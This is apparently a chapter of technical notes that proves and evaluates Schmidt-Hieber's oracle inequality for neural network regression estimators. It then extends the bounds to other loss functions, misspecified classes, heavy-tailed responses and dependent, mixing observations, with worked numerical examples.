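The setting is the regression model from the start, with standard normal noise. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of functions on $[0,1]^d$. Suppose that $f_0$ and every member of $\mathcal F$ take values in $[-F, F]$ for some $F \ge 1$, and that the covering number $\mathcal N = \mathcal N(\delta)$ is at least 3. Let $\hat f$ be any estimator that returns a member of $\mathcal F$, and let $\Delta_n$ be its optimisation gap. As before, $\bar R$ is the expected excess risk of $\hat f$, and $\bar R_n$ is its expected squared distance from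 $f_0$ at the sample inputs. Then for all $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ in $(0,1]$,

$$\bar R \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)^2\Big[\inf_{f\in\mathcal F} R(f) + F^2\,\frac{18\log\mathcal N + 72}{n\epsilon} + 32\delta F + \Delta_n\Big]$$

and

$$\bar R \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)^2\Delta_n - F^2\,\frac{18\log\mathcal N + 76}{n\epsilon} - 38\delta F .$$

The free parameter $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the noise variables $\varepsilon_i$.

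The lemma depends on the function class only through its covering number and its best member, and on the training algorithm only through $\Delta_n$, with no reference to neural networks. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* can therefore apply it unchanged to networks with smooth activation functions. That paper sets $\epsilon = 1$, so the factor in front is 4.

An earlier version of the lemma required $f$ and $f_0$ to take values in $[0,F]$. Schmidt-Hieber widened the range to $[-F,F]$ in the published version. The constants stayed the same because the proof already allowed $f$ and $f_0$ to differ by as much as $2F$.

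We may assume $\log\mathcal N \le n$, since both inequalities are trivial when $\log\mathcal N > n$. In that case the upper bound is larger than $4F^2$, which the excess risk never exceeds, and the lower bound is negative because the optimisation gap is never more than $8F^2$.

### Step I: from the sample inputs to new inputs

Most of this step is already done. Replacing $\hat f$ by its nearest centre, averaging over a ghost sample and bounding the largest scaled sum $T$ gave

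$$|\bar R - \bar R_n| \le 2c\sqrt{\bar R} + d, \qquad c^2 = F^2\,\frac{9\log\mathcal N+64}{n}, \qquad d = F^2\,\frac{6\log\mathcal N + 11}{n} + 26\delta F .$$

Splitting the square root then removed $\bar R$ from the right-hand side. The same step works for any non-negative numbers, and Step III needs it in this general form. If $|a - b| \le 2c\sqrt a + d$, then for every $\epsilon$ in $(0,1]$

$$(1-\epsilon)\,b - d - \frac{c^2}{\epsilon} \;\le\; a \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)(b+d) + \frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{\epsilon}\,c^2 .$$

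For the upper bound, apply $2xy \le x^2 + y^2$ in the form

$$2c\sqrt a \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\,a + \frac{1+\epsilon}{\epsilon}\,c^2 .$$

Moving the multiple of $a$ to the left side leaves $a/(1+\epsilon)$ there, and multiplying by $1+\epsilon$ gives the upper bound. The lower bound follows in the same way, with $1-\epsilon$ in place of $1+\epsilon$.

Put $a = \bar R$ and $b = \bar R_n$. Since $\epsilon \le 1$, we have $1 \le (1+\epsilon)/(2\epsilon)$, which lets us merge the part of $d$ that contains $\log\mathcal N$ with the $c^2$ term:

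$$\bar R \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\Big(\bar R_n + (1+\epsilon)\,F^2\,\frac{12\log\mathcal N+70}{n\epsilon} + 26\delta F\Big).$$

The 12 is 9 from $c^2$ plus half of the 6 in $d$. In the other direction,

$$\bar R \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)\bar R_n - F^2\,\frac{15\log\mathcal N + 75}{n\epsilon} - 26\delta F .$$

Ou and Bölcskei reach the same order without a scaled maximum. For each centre they subtract twice the corresponding sample average from a mean, then bound the expected value of the largest difference. When $\log\mathcal N < n$, their bound is of order $\log\mathcal N/n$, whereas the standard bound on such a maximum would be of order $\sqrt{\log\mathcal N/n}$.

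### Step II: how well the network can follow the noise

Step II bounds the noise term, the second source of the selection bias. For any estimator $\tilde f$ with values in $\mathcal F$,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\tilde f(X_i)\Big]\Big| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\bar R_n(\tilde f)\,(3\log\mathcal N+1)}{n}} + 6\delta ,$$

where $\bar R_n(\tilde f)$ is the expected squared distance of $\tilde f$ from $f_0$ at the sample inputs.

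Replace $\tilde f$ by its nearest centre $f_{j'}$. Each term changes by at most $\delta|\varepsilon_i|$, and the mean of $|\varepsilon_i|$ is about 0.8, so this costs at most $2\delta$. Next subtract $f_0$ from the centre, which costs nothing because $f_0$ is a fixed function. What remains is a sum that we can write as a length times a direction. For each centre let

$$\xi_j = \frac{\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,(f_j(X_i) - f_0(X_i))}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_j(X_i)-f_0(X_i))^2}} .$$

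Given the inputs, every $\xi_j$ is a weighted sum of independent normal variables whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is standard normal. (If a centre agrees with $f_0$ on the whole sample, its sum is zero and we can ignore it.) But the index $j'$ depends on the noise, so $\xi_{j'}$ is not normal. A network that fits the noise well is one whose $\xi_{j'}$ is unusually large, so we bound $\xi_{j'}^2$ by the largest $\xi_j^2$ over all $\mathcal N$ centres.

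The expected value of this maximum is easy to bound. A standard normal variable satisfies $\mathbb P(\xi^2 > u) \le e^{-u/2}$, so the maximum exceeds $u$ with probability at most $\mathcal N e^{-u/2}$. This is below 1 only for $u > 2\log\mathcal N$. Integrating the tail gives

$$\mathbb E\max_j \xi_j^2 \;\le\; 2\log\mathcal N + \int_{2\log\mathcal N}^\infty \mathcal N e^{-u/2}\,du \;=\; 2\log\mathcal N + 2 ,$$

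which is at most the $3\log\mathcal N + 1$ in the lemma, because $\mathcal N \ge 3$.

The noise sum for the centre is $\sqrt n\,\xi_{j'}$ times the root-mean-square distance between $f_{j'}$ and $f_0$ on the sample. That distance is at most $\delta$ more than the distance for $\tilde f$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the distance from $\xi_{j'}$, as in the Bernstein argument. Since $\log\mathcal N \le n$, the extra $\delta$ contributes at most $4\delta$, which brings the total to $6\delta$.

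The factor $\sqrt{\bar R_n(\tilde f)}$ makes a fast rate possible. A function close to $f_0$ at the sample inputs can fit little of the noise, so its noise term is also small.

### Step III: comparison with a fixed network

Up to its optimisation gap, $\hat f$ fits the sample at least as well as any fixed $f$ in the class. In expectation, the empirical risk of $\hat f$ is therefore at most that of $f$ plus $\Delta_n$. Expand the squares on both sides. The average of $\varepsilon_i^2$ cancels, and the noise terms of the fixed functions $f$ and $f_0$ have mean zero, which leaves

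$$\bar R_n \;\le\; R(f) + \Delta_n + \mathbb E\Big[\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\hat f(X_i)\Big].$$

Step II bounds the last term by a multiple of $\sqrt{\bar R_n}$. This again puts the unknown on both sides, now with $a = \bar R_n$, $b = 0$, $c^2 = (3\log\mathcal N+1)/n$ and $d = R(f) + 6\delta + \Delta_n$. Solving as in Step I and choosing the best $f$ gives

$$\bar R_n \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\Big[\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f) + 6\delta + \frac{6\log\mathcal N+2}{n\epsilon} + \Delta_n\Big].$$

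We now insert this into the upper bound from Step I. The noise part has no factor $F^2$, but we can multiply it by $F^2$ without making the bound smaller because $F \ge 1$. The $12\log\mathcal N+70$ from sampling the inputs and the $6\log\mathcal N+2$ from the noise then add up to $18\log\mathcal N+72$, and the two resolution terms add up to at most $32\delta F$. This proves the upper bound.

### Step IV: the lower bound

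Let $\tilde f$ be an exact empirical minimiser. By the definition of the optimisation gap,

$$\bar R_n(\hat f) - \bar R_n(\tilde f) = \Delta_n + \mathbb E\Big[\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\hat f(X_i)\Big] - \mathbb E\Big[\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\tilde f(X_i)\Big].$$

Step II applies to both noise terms. The one for $\tilde f$ is at most

$$\bar R_n(\tilde f) + \frac{3\log\mathcal N+1}{n} + 6\delta ,$$

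and its first piece cancels against the $\bar R_n(\tilde f)$ on the left. The proof therefore never needs to know how good the exact minimiser is. The one for $\hat f$ is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\,\bar R_n(\hat f) + \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{3\log\mathcal N+1}{n} + 6\delta .$$

Collecting terms gives

$$\bar R_n(\hat f) \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)\Big(\Delta_n - \frac{3\log\mathcal N+1}{n\epsilon} - 12\delta\Big),$$

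and the lower bound from Step I turns this into the second inequality of the lemma.

So a large optimisation gap forces a large excess risk. In the running example with $n = 10$ million and $\delta = 1/n$, suppose that $f_0$ belongs to the class but training stops at an expected empirical risk 0.1 above the minimum. With the best choice of $\epsilon$ for each side, the excess risk lies between 0.022 and 0.205. The lower bound is informative only for large $n$. At $n = 100{,}000$, the same gap makes it negative for every $\epsilon$.

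### What ε trades

The estimator depends on neither $\epsilon$ nor $\delta$. The bound holds for all their values, and we can pick whichever values make it smallest. Let $A$ collect the approximation error, the optimisation gap and the resolution term, and let $S = F^2(18\log\mathcal N+72)/n$. The upper bound is then

$$(1+\epsilon)^2\Big(A + \frac{S}{\epsilon}\Big).$$

The best $\epsilon$ solves $2A\epsilon^2 + S\epsilon = S$. If $A = 0$, this gives $\epsilon = 1$ and a bound of $4S$. If $A = S$, it gives $\epsilon = 1/2$ and a bound of $6.75S$, compared with $8S$ at $\epsilon = 1$. If $A = 10S$, it gives $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a bound of $21.6S$, compared with $44S$ at $\epsilon = 1$.

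When $A$ is much larger than $S$, the minimum is approximately $A + 2\sqrt{2AS}$. The factor on the approximation error is then nearly 1, but for fixed $A$ the remainder shrinks only as $\sqrt{S}$, which is the slow rate. The fast rate requires either a factor noticeably above 1 or an approximation error that shrinks as the sample grows. The factor does not matter for deriving rates, and $\epsilon = 1$ is the usual choice.

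### Why δ is usually 1/n

For networks with bounded weights, $\log\mathcal N$ grows only like the number of parameters times $\log(1/\delta)$, so a small $\delta$ does not increase $\log\mathcal N$ much. Setting $\delta = 1/n$ makes the resolution term $32F/n$, which is negligible next to the entropy term, and adds one $\log n$ per parameter to $\log\mathcal N$.

The choice is convenient but not optimal. With the entropy bound from Lemma 5, the sum of the two terms is smallest at

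$$\delta = \frac{18\,F\,(s+1)}{32\,\epsilon\,n} .$$

In the running example with $\epsilon = 1$, this is about $85/n$. At $n = 100{,}000$ it lowers the bound by 13%, from 2.88 to 2.51, while a finer cover with $\delta = 1/n^2$ would raise it to 4.13. A much coarser cover makes the bound worse in large samples. With $\delta = 1/\sqrt n$ and $n = 10$ million, the resolution term alone is 0.040, which is more than the whole bound at $\delta = 1/n$.

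For richer classes, $\delta = 1/n$ is a bad choice. The functions on $[0,1]$ with slope at most 1 have metric entropy of order $1/\delta$, so at $\delta = 1/n$ the entropy term $1/(n\delta)$ would be of order 1 and the bound would be useless. Balancing $1/(n\delta)$ against $\delta$ gives $\delta = 1/\sqrt n$ instead.

With $\delta = 1/n$ and the entropy bound for networks that have at most $s$ non-zero parameters, the lemma becomes Theorem 2 of Schmidt-Hieber:

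$$\bar R \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)^2\Big(\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\|f-f_0\|_\infty^2 + \Delta_n\Big) + C_\epsilon F^2\,\frac{(s+1)\log\big(n(s+1)^L p_0\,p_{L+1}\big)}{n},$$

where $C_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$. The approximation error is now in the sup-norm, which is larger but easier to combine with theorems on network approximation. The depth $L$ multiplies $\log(s+1)$, so for a fixed number of non-zero parameters the remainder grows in proportion to depth. Schmidt-Hieber points out that practitioners have also seen plain networks get worse when they add too many layers. Residual networks can overcome this, but they do not have the form that the theorem covers.

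### Where the assumptions enter

The Bernstein argument in Step I uses the bound $F$ on the functions to limit both the size and the variance of the terms. The boundedness assumption applies to the functions, not the responses.

**Normal noise** matters only in Step II, where it makes every $\xi_j$ standard normal. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the bound on the maximum is $\sigma^2$ times as large. Schmidt-Hieber remarks that the proof extends easily to other noise distributions, but the logarithm depends on light tails. For sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution, $\mathbb P(\xi_j^2 > u)$ is at most $2e^{-u/(2\sigma^2)}$ for a suitable $\sigma$, and the maximum has expected value at most $2\sigma^2(\log(2\mathcal N)+1)$. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the risk for sub-Gaussian noise, but they require the fitted function to come within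 a fixed amount of the smallest empirical risk on every sample, while Schmidt-Hieber requires this only on average. If we assume only that the noise has finite variance, the same argument can only bound the maximum by the sum of the $\mathcal N$ second moments, which replaces $\log\mathcal N$ with $\mathcal N$.

The proof uses **independence** in several places. Bernstein's inequality requires independent inputs, and the ghost sample requires new inputs from the same distribution. In Step II the noise must be independent across observations and have mean zero given the inputs, or else a fixed function would also correlate with it. The sums and the $\xi_j$ for different centres are strongly dependent because they all come from the same data, but the union bound holds under any dependence.

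### Slips in the published proof

The lemma has needed repairs more than once. A footnote in Suzuki's *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (2018) reports technical flaws in the proof from the 2017 preprint, including an incorrect use of a uniform bound to derive the estimator's risk.

Schmidt-Hieber and Vu corrected the version that appeared in 2020. Three of their corrections affect this argument. Two restore a factor $F$ that was missing from the floor of $r_j$ and from the tail bound for $T$, and the third fixes the grid size in the proof of Lemma 5. With the corrected floor, the term $(6\log\mathcal N+11)/n$ in $d$ carries a factor $F^2$ where the original had $F$. The statement of Step I already has $F^2$ in front of every term, so no constant changes and the lemma still holds.

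The 2019 version contains another error that is not on their list. Its proof that the expected maximum of the squared normal variables is at most $3\log\mathcal N+1$ integrates over only one tail of the normal distribution, so one term is missing a factor of 2. The tail argument in Step II avoids this error and gives the same bound for $\mathcal N \ge 3$.

### The running example in numbers

Now we can evaluate the bound for the running example. Suppose that $f_0$ belongs to the class, so that the approximation error is zero, and that training finds an exact empirical minimiser. Take $F = 1$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 1/n$. What remains is the stochastic part,

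$$4\Big[\frac{18\log\mathcal N+72}{n} + \frac{32}{n}\Big], \qquad \log\mathcal N \le 151\,\log(6\cdot 726^2\cdot n).$$

| Observations $n$ | Bound on $\log\mathcal N$ | Bound on the excess risk | $150/n$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,998 | 2.88 | 0.0015 | 1,920 |
| 300,000 | 4,164 | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,346 | 0.31 | 0.00015 | 2,090 |
| 10,000,000 | 4,694 | 0.034 | 0.000015 | 2,260 |

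The bound is vacuous until $n$ reaches about 300,000, or 2,000 observations per parameter. The constant function 1/2 has error at most 1/4, and the bound falls below that only at about 1.26 million observations.

The fourth column is the average excess risk, at the sample inputs, of linear regression with 150 coefficients when the true function is linear in them. It is only a rough guide to the scale of a network's excess risk. The bound is about 2,000 times the value in that column.

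Nearly all of this comes from two factors: the constant $4 \times 18 = 72$ in front of $\log\mathcal N/n$, and the metric entropy per parameter, which is about 27. Their product is a little under 2,000. Step I contributes 48 of the 72, and the noise contributes the other 24.

Other published constants can be much larger. *Analysis of the rate of convergence of neural network regression estimates* (2019) uses the theorem of Györfi and colleagues, with responses truncated at a level $\beta_n$. Rescaling everything by $\beta_n$ reduces the fourth power in the theorem's exponent to a square. Integrating the resulting tail bound gives a stochastic error of about $5{,}136\,\beta_n^2\log\mathcal N/n$. With a cut-off of 5, which about three in 100,000 responses could exceed in the running example, the factor multiplying $\log\mathcal N/n$ is about 128,000 instead of 72.

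The constant 72 is itself far from the best that this method can give. Suppose we use the shorter route from the previous section in Step I, keep $2\log\mathcal N+2$ in Step II, and count the cover with a plain grid on all 150 parameters. The upper bound becomes

$$\bar R \;\le\; 4\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f) + \frac{58}{3}\cdot\frac{\log\mathcal N+1}{n} + 30\delta + 4\Delta_n .$$

At $n = 100{,}000$ the stochastic part falls from 2.88 to 0.53. It drops below 1 at about 51,000 observations, which is still about 340 per parameter.

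The logarithm, which comes from the union bound over a very fine cover, is harder to remove. Two neighbouring centres have almost the same $\xi_j$ and sums, so controlling one nearly controls the other, but the union bound adds their failure probabilities in full. In the running example at $n = 100{,}000$, each parameter has 92 million grid values, and most of them represent networks that we could not distinguish with any sample of that size.

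## Other losses, misspecified classes and dependent observations

The lemma of the previous section assumes squared loss, normal noise and independent observations. Much of its proof also works without them. Let $\ell(a, y)$ be the cost of predicting $a$ when the response is $y$, and let $f^*$ be the best predictor among all functions, which is $f_0$ for squared loss. The *excess loss* of $f$ is

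$$q_f(X,Y) = \ell(f(X),Y) - \ell(f^*(X),Y),$$

and its expectation is the excess risk $R(f)$. Jiao and colleagues derive both rates from four assumptions:

1. The excess loss is bounded, $|q_f| \le M$ for every $f$ in the class.
2. The loss is Lipschitz, so changing a prediction by $t$ changes the excess loss by at most $\Lambda t$.
3. The class is bounded, $|f| \le F$.
4. The variance condition holds, $\mathbb E[q_f^2] \le \nu\,\mathbb E[q_f]$ for some constant $\nu$.

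The first three give the slow rate. If $\mathcal N$ is the covering number at radius $\delta$, measured on the sample, then

$$\mathbb E \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|R(f) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n q_f(X_i,Y_i)\Big| \;\le\; 2M\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2\mathcal N)}{n}} + 2\Lambda\delta .$$

The excess risk of the fitted network is then at most the approximation error, plus the optimisation gap, plus this quantity. With the variance condition, peeling gives a bound of order $(M+\nu)\log\mathcal N/n$. For a sup-norm cover, Bernstein's inequality at each centre gives explicit constants:

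$$\mathbb E R(\hat f) \;\le\; 2\inf_{f\in\mathcal F} R(f) + 2\Delta_n + \Big(2\nu + \frac{8M}{3}\Big)\frac{\log\mathcal N+1}{n} + 3\Lambda\delta .$$

Suppose that the running example's network estimates the probability of a yes/no response, coded 1 and 0, under squared loss. Both losses then lie in $[0,1]$, so $M = 1$, and a short calculation gives $\nu = 4/3$. The factor in front of $\log\mathcal N/n$ is 16/3. For the slow rate, Hoeffding's inequality at each centre gives $\sqrt{\log\mathcal N/(2n)}$, a quarter of the general bound above. With $\delta = 1/n$, a true function inside the class and exact minimisation, the two bounds are:

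| Observations $n$ | Slow-rate bound | Fast-rate bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.141 | 0.213 |
| 300,000 | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.0025 |

Below about 235,000 observations the slow-rate bound is the smaller one. Both are valid, so one can always use whichever is smaller.

### Which losses satisfy the variance condition

The variance condition holds with $\nu = \Lambda^2/c$ if the excess risk is at least $c\,\mathbb E[(f-f^*)^2]$ and the loss is Lipschitz, so that $\mathbb E[q_f^2] \le \Lambda^2\,\mathbb E[(f-f^*)^2]$. The crucial requirement is that the expected loss curves upwards around its minimum.

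For squared loss, functions with values in $[0,F]$ and noise with finite variance $\sigma^2$, the constant is $\nu = F^2 + 4\sigma^2$.

The logistic loss for labels 0 and 1 is $\log(1+e^{a}) - ya$, where $a$ is a score and $f^*$ is the true log-odds. Ma and Liu obtain the condition from the second derivative of the loss, which is positive on any bounded range of scores. The resulting constant is poor because the second derivative can be as small as 0.197 for scores in $[-1,1]$, 0.0066 for $[-5,5]$ and 0.000045 for $[-10,10]$, which gives $\nu$ of about 10, 300 and 44,000 respectively.

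A direct argument does much better. The excess loss is $t = \log(p^*(Y)/p(Y))$, where $p^*$ and $p$ are the true and predicted probabilities of the label that occurred. Since $e^{-t}$ has mean 1, the excess risk equals $\mathbb E[e^{-t} + t - 1]$. The ratio $t^2/(e^{-t}+t-1)$ increases with $t$, and $t$ is at most $F$ when the scores and the true log-odds lie in $[-F,F]$. So the variance condition holds with

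$$\nu = \frac{F^2}{F - 1 + e^{-F}},$$

which is 2.7, 6.2 and 11.1 for the same three ranges.

The absolute loss $|a-y|$ is piecewise linear in $a$, so any curvature in the expected loss comes from the distribution of the responses. The best prediction is the conditional median, and the slope of the expected loss at $a$ is $2G(a)-1$, where $G$ is the distribution function of the response at that input. If the response has density at least $b$ between the median and the prediction, the excess risk is at least $b\,\mathbb E[(f-f^*)^2]$, so $\nu = 1/b$. With standard normal noise and functions in $[0,1]$, this density is at least 0.24, so $\nu$ is about 4.

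The quantile loss at level $\tau$ is $\tau$ per unit when the prediction is too low and $1-\tau$ per unit when it is too high, and the $\tau$-quantile minimises the expected loss. The same argument gives $\nu = 2\max(\tau,1-\tau)^2/b$, where $b$ is now a lower bound on the density between the quantile and the prediction.

Without such a density, the condition can fail. Let the response be 1 with probability $1/2+\gamma$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the input. The median is 1. Under absolute loss, the prediction 0 has excess loss $+1$ when the response is 1 and $-1$ when it is 0. This excess loss has mean $2\gamma$ and second moment 1, so $\nu$ must be at least $1/(2\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.05$. No fixed $\nu$ works for all $\gamma$.

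Deng and colleagues use nearly this example for the lower bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ mentioned earlier. They choose $\gamma = 1/(6\sqrt n)$, and predicting the wrong median increases the expected loss in proportion to $\gamma$. Here $\nu = 1/(2\gamma) = 3\sqrt n$, so the fast-rate bound is of order $\log\mathcal N/\sqrt n$. Under squared loss the best prediction is the probability itself, and misjudging it by $\gamma$ increases the expected loss by only $\gamma^2$. This increase is of order $1/n$ and gives their other lower bound. So neither $n^{-1/2}$ nor $n^{-1}$ can be improved in general.

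These are worst cases in which the distribution changes with $n$. For a fixed $\gamma$ in the coin example, the variance condition holds and the rate is eventually fast.

Deng and colleagues also prove a lower bound for regression with standard normal noise. In the limit of large $n$, the worst-case excess risk of any estimator, multiplied by $n$, is at least the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For the running example, the lower bound on the risk is about $130/n$, or 0.000013 at 10 million observations. The upper bound from the complete lemma was 0.034, about 2,600 times as large.

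For the slow rate, *chaining* removes the factor $\log n$ inside the square root by adding up contributions from covers of all resolutions instead of relying on one very fine cover. However, the proof gives a bound with a constant of 48 in front. For the running example with absolute loss and 10 million observations, this bound is about 0.76, compared with 0.015 from the single fine cover.

The loss affects the approximation error too. If we know only that the loss is $\Lambda$-Lipschitz, we can bound the excess risk by $\Lambda\,\mathbb E|f-f^*|$. To bound it by a multiple of the squared distance, we also need an upper bound on the curvature of the expected loss, which for absolute loss means an upper bound on the noise density. With standard normal noise, a network within 0.01 of the median function has an excess risk of at most 0.00004, while the Lipschitz bound gives 0.01.

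### The constant in front of the approximation error

The approximation error has a coefficient of one in the slow-rate bound and two in the fast-rate bound. A class of only two functions shows that a better proof alone cannot remove this factor of two.

Let the class consist of the constants 0 and 1. The responses are $1/2 + \gamma$ plus standard normal noise, so the class is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the true function. The excess risks are

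$$R(0) = (\tfrac12+\gamma)^2, \qquad R(1) = (\tfrac12-\gamma)^2,$$

and they differ by $2\gamma$. Least squares returns 1 when the average response exceeds 1/2 and returns 0 otherwise. It picks the wrong function with probability $\Phi(-\gamma\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

At $\gamma = 0.75/\sqrt n$, the probability of choosing the worse function is 0.23, and the expected excess risk over the better function is $0.34/\sqrt n$. For $n = 10{,}000$ this is 0.0034, while $\log 2/n$ is 0.00007. So no constant $C$ makes $\mathbb E R(\hat f) \le \inf_f R(f) + C\log\mathcal N/n$ hold for all $n$ and $\gamma$. Other ways of choosing between the two functions have the same problem, because data with $+\gamma$ look almost like data with $-\gamma$.

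Multiplying the approximation error by 1.1 adds more than 0.02 to the bound, because the better function has excess risk close to 1/4. From about $n = 300$, this increase covers all the extra risk from choosing the worse function, so the bound needs no remainder term.

The variance condition explains the difference, because whether it holds depends on the function we compare with. Relative to the true function, both constants have a large excess risk, so the condition holds easily. Relative to the better constant, the other constant's excess loss is $2Y-1$, which has mean $2\gamma$ and second moment $4+4\gamma^2$. The ratio of the second moment to the mean is about $2/\gamma$, so the condition fails as $\gamma$ shrinks. Jiao and colleagues compare with the best predictor overall, and their fast-rate bound has the factor 2. For bounded losses, Deng and colleagues assume the variance condition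 relative to the best function in the class, and their fast-rate bound has a factor of exactly 1.

For squared loss this stronger assumption holds if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Let $f^\circ$ be the best function in such a class. Moving from $f^\circ$ towards any other member $f$ cannot reduce the distance to $f_0$, and this implies

$$R(f) - R(f^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathbb E\big[(f(X)-f^\circ(X))^2\big].$$

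Adding all constants between 0 and 1 to the example would make it convex, and least squares would then have an error of about $1/n$.

Network classes are generally not convex. The average of two networks with 10 units per layer is a network with 20 units per layer, and usually no network with 10 computes the same function. Ma and Liu's class is convex because their networks are weighted sums of fixed building blocks, and training changes only the weights.

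The factor multiplying the approximation error matters most for a fixed architecture that approximates the true function poorly. If the approximation error is 0.05, a bound with factor 4 never falls below 0.2, however large the sample, while the slow-rate bound approaches 0.05.

### Responses without a bound

For squared loss, the excess loss is $(f-f_0)(f+f_0-2Y)$, so it is unbounded if the responses are unbounded. Schmidt-Hieber's proof avoids this problem by treating the noise separately. Otherwise, as Jiao and colleagues note, sub-Gaussian responses need truncation or a proof designed for unbounded losses.

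Truncation replaces every response beyond a cut-off with the cut-off value. This slightly changes the function to be estimated, but the change is tiny for normal noise. In the running example with $n = 100{,}000$, truncating at $-4.8$ and $5.8$, which are $\sqrt{2\log n}$ beyond the ends of $[0,1]$, changes the function by less than $10^{-6}$.

Only the range $M$ depends on the cut-off $\beta$, growing in proportion to it. The variance constant $\nu$ stays at 5, because truncation cannot increase the variance of the noise. The factor in front of $\log\mathcal N/n$ is then about 27, compared with about 19 when the noise is handled separately as in the previous section. For normal noise, truncation therefore multiplies one of the two terms by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. In theorems that contain the square of the cut-off, this factor is of order $\log n$.

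Heavier tails cost more than logarithms. Suppose that the responses only have a bounded $p$-th moment at every input, for some $p > 1$. The cut-off then shifts the true function by up to order $\beta^{-(p-1)}$, and the squared shift enters the error. Balancing it against the stochastic term, of order $\beta\log\mathcal N/n$, gives

$$\Big(\frac{\log\mathcal N}{n}\Big)^{\frac{2p-2}{2p-1}} .$$

If $\log\mathcal N/n$ is 0.001, this is 0.0027 for $p = 4$ and 0.01 for $p = 2$, constants aside.

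Squared loss is unsuitable when the noise has no mean, as with Cauchy noise, because the regression function does not exist as a conditional expectation. Even a constant fitted by least squares does not become more accurate as $n$ grows, since the average of $n$ independent, identically distributed Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one.

For absolute loss and other $\Lambda$-Lipschitz losses, the excess loss is at most $\Lambda|f-f^*|$ whatever the response, so it is bounded whenever the class and $f^*$ are. The first three assumptions then hold without any condition on the tails of the response, provided that we define the excess risk as the mean of the excess loss, since the risk itself may be infinite. The variance condition requires only enough density near the median.

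Shen, Jiao and colleagues study such losses in *Robust Nonparametric Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, assuming that the response has a finite $p$-th moment with $p > 1$. Their rate is $n^{-(1-1/p)\,r/(r+d)}$, where $r \le 1$ measures the smoothness of the target and $d$ is the number of inputs. The factor $1-1/p$ comes from the moment condition and halves the exponent at $p = 2$. Working with the excess loss avoids such a factor, but the stochastic error then falls at the slow rate unless the variance condition holds.

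They also fit networks to simulated data in which 80% of the noise terms have variance 1 and 20% have variance 10,000. Least squares failed, while absolute, Huber and Cauchy losses gave reasonable fits. Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, did best among the losses they compared. Cauchy loss grows only logarithmically.

All moments of this noise are finite, so the squared-loss theory still applies, but with a noise variance of about 2,000. The contamination has little effect under absolute loss, raising the bound on $\nu$ from 4.1 to 5.1 for functions in $[0,1]$.

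### Dependent observations

Measurements taken over time usually depend on each other, and Bernstein's inequality for independent terms no longer applies. Kengne and Wade (2025), in *A general framework for deep learning*, assume a substitute and derive the error bounds from it. For every function $g$ with mean zero, second moment at most $\gamma^2$ and $|g| \le A$, and for all large enough $n$,

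$$\mathbb P\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(Z_i) \ge t\Big) \;\le\; C\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2\,n_{\text{eff}}}{c_1\gamma^2 + c_2 A t}\Big).$$

Here $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$, and $n_{\text{eff}} \le n$ is the effective sample size. Independent data satisfy this bound with $C = 1$, $c_1 = 2$, $c_2 = 2/3$ and $n_{\text{eff}} = n$, which gives the one-sided Bernstein inequality.

For dependent data, the effective sample size depends on how quickly the series' dependence on its past decays, a property called *mixing*. The α-mixing coefficient at gap $k$ is the largest difference between $\mathbb P(A \cap B)$ and $\mathbb P(A)\mathbb P(B)$ when $A$ concerns the past and $B$ concerns the series at least $k$ steps later. The φ-mixing coefficient is the largest difference between $\mathbb P(B \mid A)$ and $\mathbb P(B)$ over the same events, which is stricter because $A$ may be very rare. C-mixing is a weaker requirement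 than φ-mixing because it tests the dependence only on a restricted set of functions of the later observation.

Kengne and Wade collect the inequalities that other authors have proved for each type:

| Dependence | Effective sample size | At $n$ = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $n$ | 1,000,000 |
| φ-mixing, square roots of the coefficients summable | $n$ | 1,000,000 |
| α-mixing, coefficients of order $e^{-bk}$ | $n/(\log n)^2$ | 5,200 |
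| α-mixing, coefficients of order $e^{-b\sqrt k}$ | $n^{1/3}$ | 100 |
| C-mixing, coefficients of order $k^{-5}$ | $n^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

The last column leaves out the constants, which can be large. For φ-mixing they grow with the sum of the square roots of the coefficients, so dependence can still loosen the bound even though $n_{\text{eff}} = n$. The values in the table also depend on which inequalities are available. A second inequality for α-mixing, used for the fourth row, also applies when the coefficients are of order $e^{-bk}$, but it gives an effective sample size of only $\sqrt n$, or 1,000 instead of 5,200.

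Logarithms appear, roughly, because observations separated by a multiple of $\log n$ steps are almost independent when dependence fades exponentially. Keeping only observations that far apart leaves about $n/\log n$ of them, and the inequality for exponential α-mixing reduces the effective sample size by another logarithmic factor.

The rest of the proof is nearly the same as for independent data. With the variance condition, the tail bound holds for each centre, and adding up the $\mathcal N$ failure probabilities gives

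$$\mathbb E R(\hat f) \;\le\; 2\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f) + 2\Delta_n + 4(c_1\nu + c_2M)\,\frac{\log(C\mathcal N)+1}{n_{\text{eff}}} + 3\Lambda\delta .$$

The cost can be large. To have the same $n_{\text{eff}}$ as 300,000 independent observations, a series with exponential α-mixing needs about 100 million.

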